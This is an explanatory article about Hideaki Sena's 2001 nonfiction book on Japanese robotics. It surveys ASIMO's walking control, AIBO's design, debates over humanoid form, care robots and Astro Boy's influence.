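# Hideaki Sena's "Robot 21-seiki" (2001), a nonfiction survey of Japanese robotics

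## What is "Robot 21-seiki", and how did a biologist and novelist come to write it?

*Robot 21-seiki* ("21st Century Robot") is a nonfiction book about robotics by Hideaki Sena, a Japanese pharmacologist who became famous in the 1990s for his horror and science fiction. Bungeishunju published it in July 2001, when robots that walked on two legs or behaved like pets were drawing crowds in Japan. Nearly all the robots that Japanese companies made were still factory machines.

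Japan's National Diet Library catalogues 瀬名 (2001), *ロボット21世紀*, as a 318-page book in the series Bunshun Shinsho. A shinsho is a small, inexpensive paperback that explains a subject to general readers, and the format is the best evidence of whom Sena was writing for, though this book is fairly long for a shinsho. Librarians have evidently treated it both as an engineering book and as part of a novelist's work. The National Diet Library and most of the public libraries that own a copy class it under 548.3, the Japanese decimal number for automatic control and robots. Miyagi's prefectural library, in the region where Sena studied and began to publish, keeps a second copy under a 900 number, the class for literature, and the Kanagawa Museum of Modern Literature also has a copy.

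The catalogue record shows the book's subject and likely readership but not its argument, since it has no chapter titles or summary. Sena's own remark on the book from the time of writing is one sentence long. Any account of the book's argument based on these two sources is therefore inferred from his other work and the state of robotics in 2001.

### From liver cells to robots

Sena wrote stories from elementary school onwards, hoped at first to draw comics, and turned to science fiction at 14 or 15. Later, as a graduate student in pharmacology at Tohoku University in Sendai, Sena studied fatty acid metabolism in the mitochondria of rat liver. Mitochondria are small structures inside cells that supply energy. They have their own DNA, which is inherited from the mother, and biologists think they descend from bacteria that once lived inside other cells.

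Sena turned this material into the novel *Parasite Eve* (1995). Lisa Lynch explains the idea behind it in *Mitochodrial Combustion at Club Parasite*, an interview conducted by correspondence for the online journal CTheory. In 1987 American molecular biologists compared mitochondrial DNA from 136 women and traced it to one ancestral molecule, which they believed came from a woman who lived in Africa a little under 200,000 years ago. The press called her Eve. Sena imagined that the mitochondria everyone inherited from her might one day act together against their hosts. In the novel, a car accident leaves Kiyomi, the wife of the scientist Toshiaki Nagashima, brain-dead, and he keeps her liver cells growing in the laboratory. The cells become a culture of sentient mitochondria, which takes on a body resembling hers.

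*Parasite Eve* won the Japan Horror Novel Prize, topped the bestseller list, and led to a feature film, a manga and two PlayStation games. It also gave Sena an awkward reputation among scientists. A popular science book about "Mitochondrial Eve" and the selfish gene had recently sold very well in Japan, and many scientists had criticised it for questionable claims. Sena told Lynch that many of them at first put his novel in the same category. Some thought a scientist should not tell a "lie" even in a novel. But many biochemists liked it for showing what a laboratory is really like, and over time scientists came to see that Sena had "a different policy about science writing".

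The second novel, *Brain Valley* (1997), was much closer to robotics. Sena drew on brain science, research on teaching sign language to chimpanzees, and artificial life, the attempt to reproduce the behaviour of living things in software or machines. The plot also included alien abduction, near-death experiences and out-of-body experiences, which Sena tried to treat scientifically. The novel won the Nihon SF Taisho Award, which Sena likens to the American Nebula. Someone who had read about these subjects for a novel had already met much of what a roboticist needs to think about when building a machine that perceives and responds. Sena does not draw that connection in the interview, but it makes the move to robotics less surprising than a move straight from liver cells would be.

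*Brain Valley* also gave Sena some evidence of how much science general readers will tolerate. Japanese publishers often put a reply card in a book, and Sena analysed the ones that readers sent back. About 56 percent of the respondents found the novel difficult or very difficult, and 84 percent found it enjoyable or very enjoyable. Sena concluded that readers were enjoying the difficulty itself. If both figures come from the same set of cards, at least 40 percent of the respondents must have found the book both hard and enjoyable, but this doesn't establish that they enjoyed it because it was hard. People who return a card are also probably keener than most readers. Still, the responses were a reasonable basis for thinking that one could write at length about technical subjects for the public.

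Around the end of 2000, Sena was writing about robotics as nonfiction. *The August Museum*, a fantasy novel about virtual reality, Egyptian archaeology and museums, had come out in October of that year, and a popular science book, *Life with Mitochondria*, followed in December. Sena told an interviewer, "Now I am writing a nonfiction science book about robotics," and also planned several shorter pieces of robot fiction, an influenza novel and a nonfiction study of museums. The interview appeared in September 2001, two months after *Robot 21-seiki*, but the replies must be older, probably from around the turn of the year, since Sena speaks of the two books from late 2000 as new. Sena gives the robotics book no title, but the dates make it almost certain that it is *Robot 21-seiki*. The shorter robot fiction was published in the story collection *あしたのロボット* (瀬名, 2002), or "Tomorrow's Robots".

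Sena never tells Lynch why the book's subject is robots. The closest Sena comes is a list of childhood favourites. It includes Osamu Tezuka, whose manga *Astro Boy* is about a boy robot with feelings, and above all Fujio Fujiko, the joint pen name of the two artists behind *Doraemon*, about a robot cat. Sena credits the Fujiko comics with teaching the craft of science fiction. Sena was born in 1968, and many Japanese people of that age, including roboticists, grew up on the same comics, so this background explains Sena's affection for robots better than the decision to write a 318-page book about them.

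### What Sena noticed about scientists

In the interview, Lynch reads Toshiaki as a Frankenstein figure, a scientist whose pride and selfishness bring to life something he cannot control, and asks whether the novel is about the seductive power of biotechnology. Sena disagrees, answering that *Parasite Eve* is entertainment, that it exaggerates, and that it does not insist biotechnology is dangerous. Sena did want to point out that scientists sometimes "fall in love" with their cultured cells or experimental animals. They often call cancer cells cute, and some had told Sena that they could understand the feeling of culturing the cells of one's own wife.

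In Lynch's reading, Toshiaki goes wrong through arrogance, an old story about scientists that most of them can dismiss as irrelevant to their own work. Sena describes the more ordinary fondness that grows in anyone who looks after something every day, which is harder to dismiss because scientists themselves report it. His evidence is thin, since he gives no count and names nobody, and a novelist who has just published a book about a man in love with a cell culture will tend to hear such stories. It still has some value because he had worked in the same labs.

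Sena then turns to ethics, saying that most scientists in Japan "do not have a chance to think about bio-ethics". The complaint is that their jobs don't require such reflection, though they may be willing to do it. Sena sometimes took part in symposiums on the subject as a writer.

### Japanese robotics around 2000

The field Sena was about to describe consisted mostly of industrial robots, which are programmable machines, usually arms, that do manufacturing work in factories. Japanese companies began to import them from the United States in the late 1960s and soon developed their own. The robots spread quickly in the 1980s, and then the growth stopped. *Research and Development Trends in Robot Technology* (Komatsu, 2004), a review for Japan's science ministry, puts the country's robot output at about 500 billion yen a year since the 1990s, most of it for car makers and the electrical industry.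 Output of home robots was only about 5 billion yen a year when the review appeared in January 2004, even after several years of growth.

Public attention went to humanoid and entertainment robots instead. A humanoid robot has a body shaped like a person's, usually with two legs, two arms and a head. Honda's ASIMO was the best known. An entertainment robot, such as Sony's dog-shaped AIBO, amuses people or keeps them company and has no job to do. The two terms overlap because "humanoid" describes a robot's shape and "entertainment" its purpose. Komatsu lists both ASIMO and AIBO under entertainment, and describes ASIMO as a machine for receiving and guiding visitors.

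These robots differ from factory robots more in where they have to work than in how they look. A factory is what engineers call a structured environment. They arrange everything around the robot, so parts arrive in known positions and the robot repeats its programmed movements or, if it has sensors, adjusts them within a set range. Japanese safety law at the time also kept industrial robots in spaces separate from people. A home is unstructured. Furniture moves, no two living rooms are alike, and people walk about, so a robot there has to recognise what is around it before it can choose what to do. As Komatsu explains, an industrial robot can be far faster and more accurate than a human because it has a single task. A household robot needs many abilities at once, and it must not hurt anyone. Japan's success with industrial robots therefore gave it less of a head start on household robots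 than the public might have supposed.

Two months before *Robot 21-seiki* appeared, Hashimoto and Morioka (2001), two engineers at the University of Tokyo, described the contrast in similar terms in *Human Friendly Robots*. They wrote that ASIMO and Sony's small humanoid SDR-3X had set people dreaming of a real Astro Boy. Robot exhibitions were wildly popular, and the government was funding research in the hope that robots would succeed cars as the country's key industry. But the robots actually in use were in factories, or in places people cannot easily go, such as nuclear plants and outer space. Hashimoto and Morioka also remark that twentieth-century novels and films had always presented the twenty-first century as the future, almost invariably with robots in it, an expectation that Sena's title also plays on.

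Hirohiko Arai, a researcher at the state-run Mechanical Engineering Laboratory, took a much gloomier view. He organised a session on robotics as a human activity at the Robotics Society of Japan's annual conference in September 2000. In *History, Philosophy and Sociology of Robotics*, Arai wrote that industry and the universities had long been drifting apart and that the situation was critical. After the collapse of the "bubble economy", the boom in share and land prices that ended in the early 1990s, one large company after another had given up its unprofitable robot business. (Japan had 282 robot makers at the peak in 1985 and 148 in 2001.) Arai had heard of no new industry growing out of robotics. Meanwhile, academic research was flourishing, the mass media were taken with humanoids and pet robots, and robot contests were in fashion. Researchers absorbed in their own specialities found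 it increasingly hard to see the field as a whole.

Arai had a reason to make things sound urgent, because some colleagues might have thought the proposed session out of place at a technical meeting. The national laboratories were also about to lose their old status, in April 2001, and come under pressure for more concrete results. But Komatsu's review, written more than three years later during what Komatsu calls a robot boom, supports Arai's diagnosis. Komatsu still found experts doubtful about the technology's future and people in industry frustrated by the lack of any real technical advance.

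Arai's paper is useful for understanding Sena's book because of the questions it raises. Roboticists regularly debated which robots they ought to build, but Arai wanted them to ask how a researcher comes to want to build a particular robot. Arai also asked whether robotics is engineering or science, whether it is useful to society, why researchers find it interesting, and how they should respond when the public expects robots to nurse the old, clear landmines or deal with nuclear accidents. Academic research did not require anyone to answer these questions. Arai thought some researchers struggled with them privately, while others could work without considering them. Arai (2000) began the talk with a personal example, research on robot arms in which some joints have no motor. Visitors would ask what the arms were good for, and on one slide Arai raises the possibility that the work was an "academic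 fiction".

This closely resembles Sena's remark about bioethics. Both describe researchers who are absorbed in their material and whose profession gives them no occasion to ask why. Sena may have gone to the robotics laboratories to look for the same attachment that biologists feel for their cells. Robots would have made an even better case, since a roboticist can give the object of that care a face. Sena's habits as a novelist suggest this, as does the interest that roboticists later took in Sena, whose special lecture for the Robotics Society's twentieth anniversary, *SF and Robotics* (Sena, 2003), appeared in the society's journal.

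However, Sena told Lynch only that the book in progress was a science book about robotics, and did not mention the people who do it. Sena described *Life with Mitochondria*, a nonfiction book finished just before, as an introduction to recent scientific topics, tied to the plot of *Parasite Eve*. A robotics book on the same plan would have explained how the machines work and left their makers in the background. Sena was probably interested in the researchers, since that interest is central to much of Sena's earlier writing, but this is an inference, and neither the interview nor the catalogue shows how many of the 318 pages are about them.

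## What does the book say about humanoid and entertainment robots?

Neither the library record nor the interview with Lynch names a laboratory, company or researcher that Sena visited for the book, so the rest of this section describes robotics that any 2001 survey could have covered rather than summarizing Sena's chapters.

A survey of Japanese robotics in 2001 had many humanoid and entertainment robots to draw on. Honda announced ASIMO, a white humanoid 120 centimetres tall, in November 2000, and Sony had been selling AIBO since 1999. Japan's Kitano Symbiotic System Project, a research project, had built an experimental humanoid called Pino. Philstar's *Is there a Robot in the house?* (2002) describes it as 70 centimetres tall and 4.5 kilograms, with a plastic Pinocchio nose. In February 2001 Sega Toys presented its own "humanoid" toys in Tokyo, and Reuters' *JAPAN* (2001) placed the company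 in "a long line" of entertainment firms doing the same.

Komura (2001), in *Expected Appearance of Near-Future-Type Robot*, wrote that Honda's humanoid and AIBO could walk quite well and express joy and anger like a human. Komura thought the older robots might be better described as machines by comparison. Walking is a mechanical problem, and anyone can see whether a robot stays upright, but whether it expresses joy depends a good deal on the person watching.

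### How ASIMO walked

A table stays up because its weight falls between its legs. A walking robot spends much of each step on one foot while its body speeds up or slows down, so keeping its weight above that foot is not enough. Engineers instead use the zero moment point, an idea that Miomir Vukobratović developed in Belgrade around 1970. The floor presses harder on some parts of the sole than on others, and the zero moment point is where these pressures balance, so that a single push there could replace them all. The foot stays flat while this point is inside the sole. When the point reaches the edge, the foot starts to tip over that edge, and the robot cannot directly pull it flat again because there is no motor between the sole and the floor.

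A simplified formula gives its position. It treats the robot as a single mass that stays at one height and does not rotate:

p = x − (z/g)a

Here p is the position of the zero moment point along the floor, x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, z is its height, a is its forward acceleration and g is gravity, about 9.8 m/s². The floor's push must both support the robot against gravity and accelerate it forwards. To keep the body from starting to turn over, the push must pass through the centre of mass. Its forward and upward components are in the ratio a to g, so its line of action moves forwards by (z/g)a between the floor and height z. The zero moment point must therefore be that far behind the centre of mass.

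When a robot stands still or moves at a steady speed, its zero moment point is directly below its centre of mass. If the centre of mass is 0.6 m above the floor and the robot accelerates forwards at 1 m/s², the point moves back by 0.6/9.8 m, or about 6 cm. If the heel is 10 cm behind the centre of mass, this robot starts to tip backwards at about 1.6 m/s². Braking moves the point towards the toes in the same way. A robot with its centre of mass twice as high and feet of the same size would tip at half the acceleration.

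Designers use the formula in reverse. They decide where the feet will land, choose a path for the zero moment point that stays inside the soles, and calculate a body movement that produces it. Real floors never quite match the plan, so Honda's robots also had force sensors in their feet and three kinds of correction. The ankles adjusted how the soles pressed on the floor. If that was not enough, the controller accelerated the upper body in the direction the robot was about to fall, which pushed the rest of the robot the other way. It then changed the position of the next step to match.

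Turning adds a sideways acceleration. A robot walking at 0.4 m/s around a curve with a radius of half a metre accelerates towards the inside of the curve at 0.32 m/s² (the speed squared, divided by the radius). With the same centre of mass as before, that moves the zero moment point about 2 cm towards the outside. On a sole 10 cm wide, that is two of the five centimetres between the middle and the edge. To compensate, the robot has to carry its weight 2 cm further in. Shifting the weight also accelerates the body sideways and moves the point, so the controller has to start the shift before the turn. Honda's earlier humanoids used separate walking patterns for going straight and for turning, and paused between them. ASIMO's software predicted the coming movement and shifted the weight inwards in advance, as people do without noticing, so the robot could go round a corner without stopping.

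Unlike people, ASIMO kept its knees bent as it walked, so its legs could lengthen and shorten to keep its hips level, roughly as the simplified formula assumes. Honda's engineers accepted this departure from the human gait to keep the robot from falling. A later humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo, WABIAN-2, could walk with straight knees because its pelvis rotated. Its designer, Atsuo Takanishi, got the idea while working on rehabilitation for disabled people, according to Asia Research News' *Prof. Atsuo Takanishi*.

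Keeping the foot flat also doesn't help a robot that someone has pushed over. Komatsu reports that exhibitors at the 2003 Robodex exhibition in Yokohama showed a two-legged humanoid that, when pushed off balance from the front, back or side, broke its fall and then got up.

### How Sony made a machine seem alive

The best account of AIBO is a lecture that its project leader, Koji Kageyama, gave to the Engineering Academy of Japan in November 2001. The academy printed it as 景山 (2002), *Entertainment Robot AIBOの開発* ("The Development of the Entertainment Robot AIBO"). Kageyama was describing a product that was still on sale, but he was frank about how the effects worked and what had gone badly.

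The project began in 1994 with a few researchers who wanted to build an autonomous robot that could operate outside the laboratory. An engineer in the audience asked why anyone would build a robot with no use. Kageyama answered that robotics and artificial intelligence were not yet good enough for useful work in the real world, where performance counts, but might already be good enough to be fun. During the demonstration, an AIBO tried to head a ball and missed, and the audience laughed. Kageyama pointed out that such a miss was part of an entertainment robot's charm but would be a disaster in a factory.

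The first prototype took two weeks to build. It had six legs, two feelers, a camcorder battery and an 8-bit controller, and it backed away from whatever its feelers touched. The researchers enjoyed it, but it looked like an insect, and they did not think enough people liked insects to support an industry. They changed to four legs, partly because a sitting animal can gesture with its front paws. The model that went on sale in 1999 weighed 1.6 kg and had 18 movable joints, a colour camera in its head, microphones in its ears and a speaker in its mouth. The illustrator Hajime Sorayama gave it small teeth, claws and pads under its paws, which made the moulds very expensive.

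Much of the impression that AIBO was alive came from software that made it hard to predict. The program tracked six "emotions" and four "instincts", and AIBO's response to the same touch could vary with their current values. Kageyama said the team used these internal states to make its behaviour more varied and had not been trying to make a robot with feelings.

"Learning" worked in a similarly simple way. The program moved from one action to another with set probabilities, and a switch on the head registered a stroke as praise and a tap as scolding. If AIBO had, say, a 30 percent chance of raising a paw once seated, stroking its head whenever it did so would slowly increase that chance, and tapping it would reduce it. Two identical robots would therefore behave differently after some months in different homes, and an owner could say that theirs was not like the others. Sony also wrote a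 partly fixed sequence of stages that made the robot appear to grow up.

AIBO mostly played back motions that people at Sony had designed, which Kageyama thought were still more interesting to watch than motions a computer generated. Its liveliness was therefore largely the work of animators, with a program choosing which motion to play next.

Kageyama had expected owners to become attached to AIBO, but not that so many would treat it almost as a living creature. He gave no survey figures for this, and a manufacturer has good reason to say it. Sony's design of the second generation is better evidence. Many owners had talked to the first AIBO even though they knew it could not recognise speech, so Sony built the second, released in late 2000, to recognise about 50 words and answer to a name the owner chose.

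Sony offered 3,000 of the first AIBO model in Japan, at 250,000 yen each, and 2,000 in the United States. The Japanese allocation sold out over the internet in 20 minutes, for a total of 750 million yen. Sony had capped the number and built the robots to order because many people in the company doubted that anyone would buy them, so total demand is hard to judge from the sellout. Kageyama also mentioned a toy robot costing around 3,000 yen that had sold 15 million worldwide, or about 45 billion yen in sales. In department stores, parents would enjoy watching AIBO with their children and then buy a cheap imitation from the toy counter.

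Sony cut the price to 150,000 yen for the second generation and 98,000 yen for Latte and Macaron, two rounder, cuter models from 2001. The company had aimed the first AIBO at gadget lovers, but about 60 percent of users turned out to be 40 or older, especially after the second generation appeared. In November 2001 it tried a model that deliberately looked like a machine, without ears or a tail. Kageyama said he had no idea whether cute or mechanical robots would do better.

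### The dispute over human form

Someone at the lecture asked whether Sony might make a human-shaped companion for the home. Kageyama doubted it would come soon. He said a dog understands its owner only one time in three, so people expect little of a robot that looks like a dog, but they would expect much more of one that walks on two legs. On this view, a human form makes a robot harder to sell until it can do what its appearance leads people to expect.

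Shigeo Hirose (2000), in *What is Robot?*, had a more general objection. Hirose, an engineer at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, was speaking at the session Arai had organised in September 2000, two months before Honda announced ASIMO. He began with *shu-ha-ri*, a martial arts teaching in which a student first follows the master's forms faithfully, then breaks them, and finally leaves them behind. Hirose thought technologies develop the same way. Vehicle builders started with the horse and ended up with four wheels. Aircraft designers started with birds and ended up with fixed wings and propellers, and machine tools no longer resemble the hands they replaced.

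If technology develops this way, the usual definition of a robot causes trouble. Hirose's slides quote a Webster's dictionary entry that includes machines with a human form. Under such a definition, a machine that improves by abandoning the human form stops being a robot, and the word applies only to machines that still imitate people. Hirose suspected that this was why "robot" had begun to sound slightly disreputable. He proposed defining a robot as a future machine with the functions of living things, whatever its shape. A car that steers itself and talks with its driver would then be on its way to becoming a robot. He included the word "future" because people stop being impressed by machines they are used to. Someone from the Edo period, which ended in 1868, might call a modern washer-dryer a laundry robot, and Hirose expected people a hundred years later to regard Honda's humanoid as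 just another machine.

Not all of his colleagues defined the word so strictly. At the same session, Shin'ichi Yuta (2000), in *ロボット学・私論* ("A Personal View of Robotics"), described a robot as a machine with the form "and/or" the functions of a human or animal. That definition would include both Hirose's talking car and ASIMO. But Yuta also classed robots with machines that take over human labour, whose design should follow from a specific purpose, rather than with inventions that fulfil a dream, such as the electric light or the mobile phone. This puts him fairly close to Hirose on how robots should be built.

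Humanoid builders make a good point in reply: robots in the home will share spaces designed for the human body, with stairs that suit human legs and door handles and kitchen tools that suit human hands. Hirose's examples of cars, aircraft and machine tools then look weaker, because people built paved roads, runways and factories to fit those machines, and nobody is going to rebuild every house for a robot. Still, the argument supports only the body parts that a house requires, such as hands at a useful height and legs where there are stairs, and not a head with a face.

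Takanishi has another reason for building humanoids. He wants to learn about people, and calls the work "Robotic Human Science". A robot built to study human walking needs legs rather than wheels. His teacher Ichiro Kato, who began humanoid research at Waseda in 1970, also designed artificial limbs, and the rotating pelvis of WABIAN-2 is an example of clinical knowledge being used in a robot.

Hirose conceded that people readily empathise with robots, and that this had drawn talented engineers into the field and would help educational and entertainment robots to flourish. He wrote that it had also led companies to expect too much and then lose faith. The concession matters particularly for AIBO, which is meant to be likeable and is so partly because of its shape.

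Yoji Umetani, an emeritus professor at Hirose's institute, was harsher about ASIMO. In *Der Astro Boy-Diskurs*, Wagner summarises Umetani's 2005 complaint that much Japanese robotics was "dream-oriented" and had little or no practical use. Umetani compared exhibition robots, including ASIMO, to the mechanical dolls of the Edo period. ASIMO's chief developer, Masato Hirose (a different Hirose), lent this some support when he recalled that Honda's president had told the engineers in 1986 to build an Astro Boy. Wagner agrees that ASIMO served mainly to promote the company, but adds that it led to prototypes of a walking aid and a motorised unicycle, neither of which is shaped like a person, as Shigeo Hirose would have predicted.

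Sena's own view of human form does not appear in the interview or the catalogue.

Two-legged robots have since covered long distances. In April 2025 the Chinese humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran a half-marathon in Beijing in about 2 hours 40 minutes, with three battery changes and one fall. Around 2013 Honda had shifted its main focus from walking to climbing ladders and disaster work, and then to manipulation, because a robot is most valuable for what it can do with its hands. At Waseda, Tetsuya Ogata is developing a humanoid called AIREC. He argues in NCM's *When Intelligence Lives in the Body* (2026) that one cannot understand the brain in isolation from the body, which is close to Takanishi's reason for building humanoids. People still disagree about whether useful robots will keep the human shape. The American roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in September 2025 that humanoids would exchange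 their legs for wheels and that people would still call them humanoids.

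## What does the book ask about living alongside robots, and where did Sena take the questions next?

There is no record of what *Robot 21-seiki* asks about robots sharing homes and public places with people. But anyone writing about home robots in 2001 had reason to ask what people would want from a robot, whether it needed a mind or only had to seem to have one, and who would be responsible for any harm it did.

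### A robot in the house

The organisers of Robodex (Robot Dream Exposition) built their show around coexistence. Komatsu reports that in April 2003 exhibitors brought about 80 kinds of robot designed to live with people, and nearly 70,000 members of the public came in four days. One robot could watch over an empty house by detecting human outlines, recognising the faces of about ten people and raising the alarm if something was wrong. The crowds wanted to see such robots, but it is less clear whether they wanted to own one, since visitors didn't have to pay for the robots or put up with false alarms.

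TJF's *Developing Robots for Daily Life*, an introduction to the Japanese robot scene from the late 2000s, lists carrying heavy things and moving bedridden patients among the jobs people hoped robots would do, and adds that interest had recently turned to robots that respond to speech. A robot that lifts patients needs strength and a reliable grip, but it doesn't need to be good company. NEC's PaPeRo, however, was a household companion that gestured, talked and could tell up to ten voices apart. About 1,000 Paros, robots shaped like baby seals, were in use around the world as substitutes for animals, some of them in hospitals that could not admit real pets.

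A robot companion may only need to appear to have a mind. Kageyama's team at Sony gave AIBO its "emotions" to vary its behaviour, but owners talked to it anyway. Hiroshi Ishiguro, an engineer who builds robot doubles of real people, later described a similar effect in a lecture that Fujitsu published, citing his doubles of the comic storyteller Katsura Beichō and the television personality Matsuko Deluxe. He said that everyone notices at first that they are robots, but stops caring once drawn into the story or the conversation. A theatre audience comes to be drawn in and goes home afterwards, however, so its reaction may differ from that of someone who lives with a robot. Hirotaka Osawa, who studies how people interact with robots and AI, says in Keio University's *Rewriting Unreasonable Reality into "Your Own World"* (2026) that he designs "relationships", which makes the person's side of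 the exchange as much a part of the work as the machine's.

Appearing to have a mind is much less useful when a robot has to act on what it seems to understand. An AIBO that cocks its head when its owner groans has done all the owner expects, but a care robot that responds the same way may have failed to detect a stroke.

Yuta raised the question of harm at Arai's session in 2000. On one slide, he asked whether technology makes for a bright future. He answered yes up to the nineteenth century and put a question mark against the later twentieth. He wanted engineers to assess a technology's good and bad effects on society in advance, but acknowledged that this is difficult.

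Japanese law already partly settled who pays. Under the Product Liability Act, in force since 1995, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product, even if nobody can show that the manufacturer was careless. But it is hard to decide what counts as a defect in a home robot. If a robot works properly when it leaves the factory, but a year of its owner's praise and scolding teaches it to run at visitors, the manufacturer could say that the owner created the fault. The owner could reply that a safe robot would never have been able to learn this, and that the manufacturer should have expected owners to train it badly.

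### Astro Boy as a motive

Many Japanese engineers described their aim by naming a fictional character. Honda's president had asked for an Astro Boy, and according to TJF, AIBO's creator said the same idea lay behind the robot dog. That does not quite fit Kageyama's account of an insect-like first prototype. People tend to tell such stories years later, and a beloved character is good publicity, but the manga probably meant something to engineers who grew up on it.

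People usually go further and credit *Astro Boy* with making the whole country fond of humanoids. Takahashi (2003) did so in an editorial for ATR, a Japanese research institute that builds robots. Astro Boy has a mind like a human's, fights evil of his own free will, goes to school and is accepted as a friend. Takahashi wrote that, with this image in mind, most Japanese people feel positively towards humanoid robots, and that several generations of children who watched the series had become researchers. AIST (2005), the national laboratory where Arai worked, also wrote in its magazine that animated heroes had until recently dominated the public's idea of a robot.

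Takahashi offers no survey, and the manga is gloomier than the editorial suggests. The scientist who builds Astro Boy wants a replacement for his dead son, and sells the robot to a circus when it doesn't grow. Many of the later stories are about humans mistreating robots. A child could finish them fond of Astro Boy but expecting people to treat him badly.

Astro Boy also differs from the actual products. In Takahashi's description, he is a friend because no human controls his mind or body. No company could sell a machine like that, and neither ASIMO nor AIBO was an attempt at one. Engineers who said they were building Astro Boy had copied his shape or his charm, but not his independence.

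Japan celebrated Astro Boy's fictional birthday, 7 April 2003, with events around the country, including that year's Robodex. Trains left the station at Takadanobaba, the Tokyo district where he is born in the manga, to a few bars of his theme song (Web Japan, 2004). Sena marked the date with "Astro Boy Was Born on April 7, 2003", a four-page essay in *Japan Echo*, a magazine that published Japanese writing in English. He presents the birth as news in the title, but the title alone doesn't show whether he thought the manga had inspired Japan's engineers or misled them.

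### Is Japan fond of robots?

Yoshinobu Yamamoto, a professor at the University of Fukuchiyama, tells school audiences that Japanese and Western views of robots differed long before Osamu Tezuka's manga *Astro Boy* began in the early 1950s, although the prevailing theory credits the manga with Japan's fondness for robots. One early example is Gakutensoku, a robot that the biologist Makoto Nishimura built in Osaka in the late 1920s. Nishimura knew the idea of robots as slaves from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and disliked it. He wanted to make a robot that would be a friend to people and even a model for them. His robot isn't evidence of what the public thought, but the idea of a friendly robot clearly existed before Tezuka.

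Japan's robots faced a harder test outside the factory in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In the interview *Japan auf dem Weg zu einer Roboter-Gesellschaft?* (Prochaska-Meyer and Wagner 2022), Cosima Wagner identifies the disaster as a turning point. Japan had no robots ready to work reliably in the damaged reactors. Engineers had built prototypes, she says, but nobody developed them further because paying for accident robots would have implied that nuclear power was not safe. American robots went in first, which some in Japan found humiliating, and a Japanese robot, Quince, followed in June. Wagner had planned to publish her study of Japanese robot visions that year but had to rework it. It came out in 2013, about 100 pages longer than the dissertation it was based on.

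Fukushima is weak evidence about whether people like robots, because the failure was one of preparation, and liking robots would not have protected their electronics from radiation. But it did damage the belief that a country so fond of robots must also be ahead in making useful ones. Some Japanese engineers said afterwards that Astro Boy and Doraemon were fine as ideals, or for getting media attention, but that reality was different.

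The history of care robots bears more directly on coexistence. Japan is ageing and short of carers, so planners imagined a two-legged robot that would take over all of a human carer's tasks. Forecasters estimated the size of the market for 2010, but according to Wagner every forecast failed. Such a robot was much too complex and expensive, and too big for small Japanese flats. It was also dangerous, because a two-legged machine can fall on the person it is caring for. Public money gradually moved to simpler aids, such as beds that turn into wheelchairs, toilet seats that rise, and sensors that warn staff when someone with dementia is about to get out of bed. Wagner says most of these would not count as robots in Germany.

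She blames the way the machines were developed. Typically an engineer or a company guesses what carers might need, builds a prototype and then takes it to a nursing home for testing. Nobody first asks what the ward lacks, which might be more staff. In early 2020 Wagner and her colleagues asked that question in a hospital, a nursing home, a kindergarten and a home for disabled people in the city of Kanazawa. Medical staff there had worries about care robots, whereas foreign television reports show all old people in Japan loving them.

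Arai had reached a similar conclusion about the market three years before the disaster. In a 2008 lecture he spoke of the "deception" of the next-generation robot market and of a bubble sustained by "the air", a Japanese expression for a mood that nobody likes to contradict. He said he had worked on robots for more than twenty years and that none of his own techniques had ever been put to practical use.

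None of this proves that the Japanese dislike robots. Interviewees have told Wagner that manufacturers call a walking frame with electronics a robot because the word sounds modern and pleasant in Japan, which is some evidence that people there are fond of robots. But the care market shows that people can enjoy the word, the manga and an afternoon at Robodex without wanting to live with a robot or have one bathe their mother.

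The peaceful image of Japanese robotics has also suffered. Japanese roboticists used to stress that their work, unlike much American research, was only for civilian use. But during Wagner's fieldwork in 2006 and 2007, professors told her in confidence that they cooperated with the Japanese military and that no website mentioned it. The defence ministry has since begun to fund such research openly.

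The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson objects to the official picture of the robot household. According to *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, Anthropology Book Forum's review of her 2018 book, she argues that government programmes such as Innovation 25 look innovative but are not socially innovative, because old ideas about gender and the family shape the robots. If she is right, the question of what people would want from a robot at home is partly about who does the housework now and whether anyone else in the family would have done it.

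### Sena's lecture to the roboticists

Sena followed the survey in 2002 with a book of stories, *Tomorrow's Robots*. Bungeishunju reissued it in 2005 as *Hal*, which is also the name of the computer that kills crew members in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Sena's most direct contact with robot builders was his anniversary lecture for the Robotics Society, "SF and Robotics", one of two that the society printed in 2003. The other, "Robotics and Society in 21st Century" in *RSJ 20th Aniversary*, was by Tachibana (2003), a journalist best known for exposing the finances of the prime minister Kakuei Tanaka in the 1970s. For their society's twentieth anniversary, the engineers chose writers to give both special lectures and treated science fiction as a subject alongside society at large.

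*Materials of Imagination* (Kemiksiz, 2019), an anthropological study based partly on nine months in a Japanese robotics laboratory, describes ideas passing back and forth between fiction and engineering. The robot began as a character in *R.U.R.*, and engineers took over the name. When asked what humanoids were currently good for, Kemiksiz answered "not much". The laboratory's robots kept breaking down, and the only robots Kemiksiz saw work almost flawlessly were in a car factory. Those robots did not look human and could not sense their surroundings. Research on humanoids kept growing anyway. Kemiksiz concludes that it must draw on something besides usefulness, and that much of this comes from stories.

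Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which appeared in a 1942 story, are the best example of a fictional idea becoming a rule. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must also obey humans unless that would break the First Law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the other two. Asimov's robots risk a fatal breakdown if they even consider breaking the laws. He later added a law that ranks above the rest and puts humanity as a whole before any individual. Researchers have since run laboratory experiments based on the laws, though when Asimov wrote them he did not expect real robots ever to exist.

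Asimov's laws give awkward results in a home. Suppose an old man with a damaged liver tells his robot to bring the whisky. The Second Law requires the robot to obey, but the First Law forbids it to let him come to harm and takes priority. The robot will therefore keep refusing and, if it is consistent, pour the bottle away. A human carer would have to weigh the man's health against his right to run his own life, and might well bring the whisky, but Asimov's ranking leaves no room for that judgment. The laws also don't settle who should pay compensation when a robot hurts somebody, since in the stories the safeguard is supposed to be in the robot's brain already.

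The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, whom Kemiksiz quotes, forgave Asimov many things but not his laws of robotics. The artificial man was a villain in old legends, and Asimov reversed this by making his robots "doomed to eternal goodness by engineers". Lem thought this gave a false picture of what was possible. His objection doesn't apply to Astro Boy as Takahashi describes him, because Astro Boy chooses to be good. So a Japanese roboticist in 2003 had inherited two incompatible ideals, the servant who has to obey and the friend who is free to refuse.

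The journal's record does not show how Sena dealt with any of this in front of the society, but his next projects suggest that he thought the stories deserved study. In 2004 he produced *Robot Opera*, an anthology whose English subtitle refers to both robot fiction and "robot culture".

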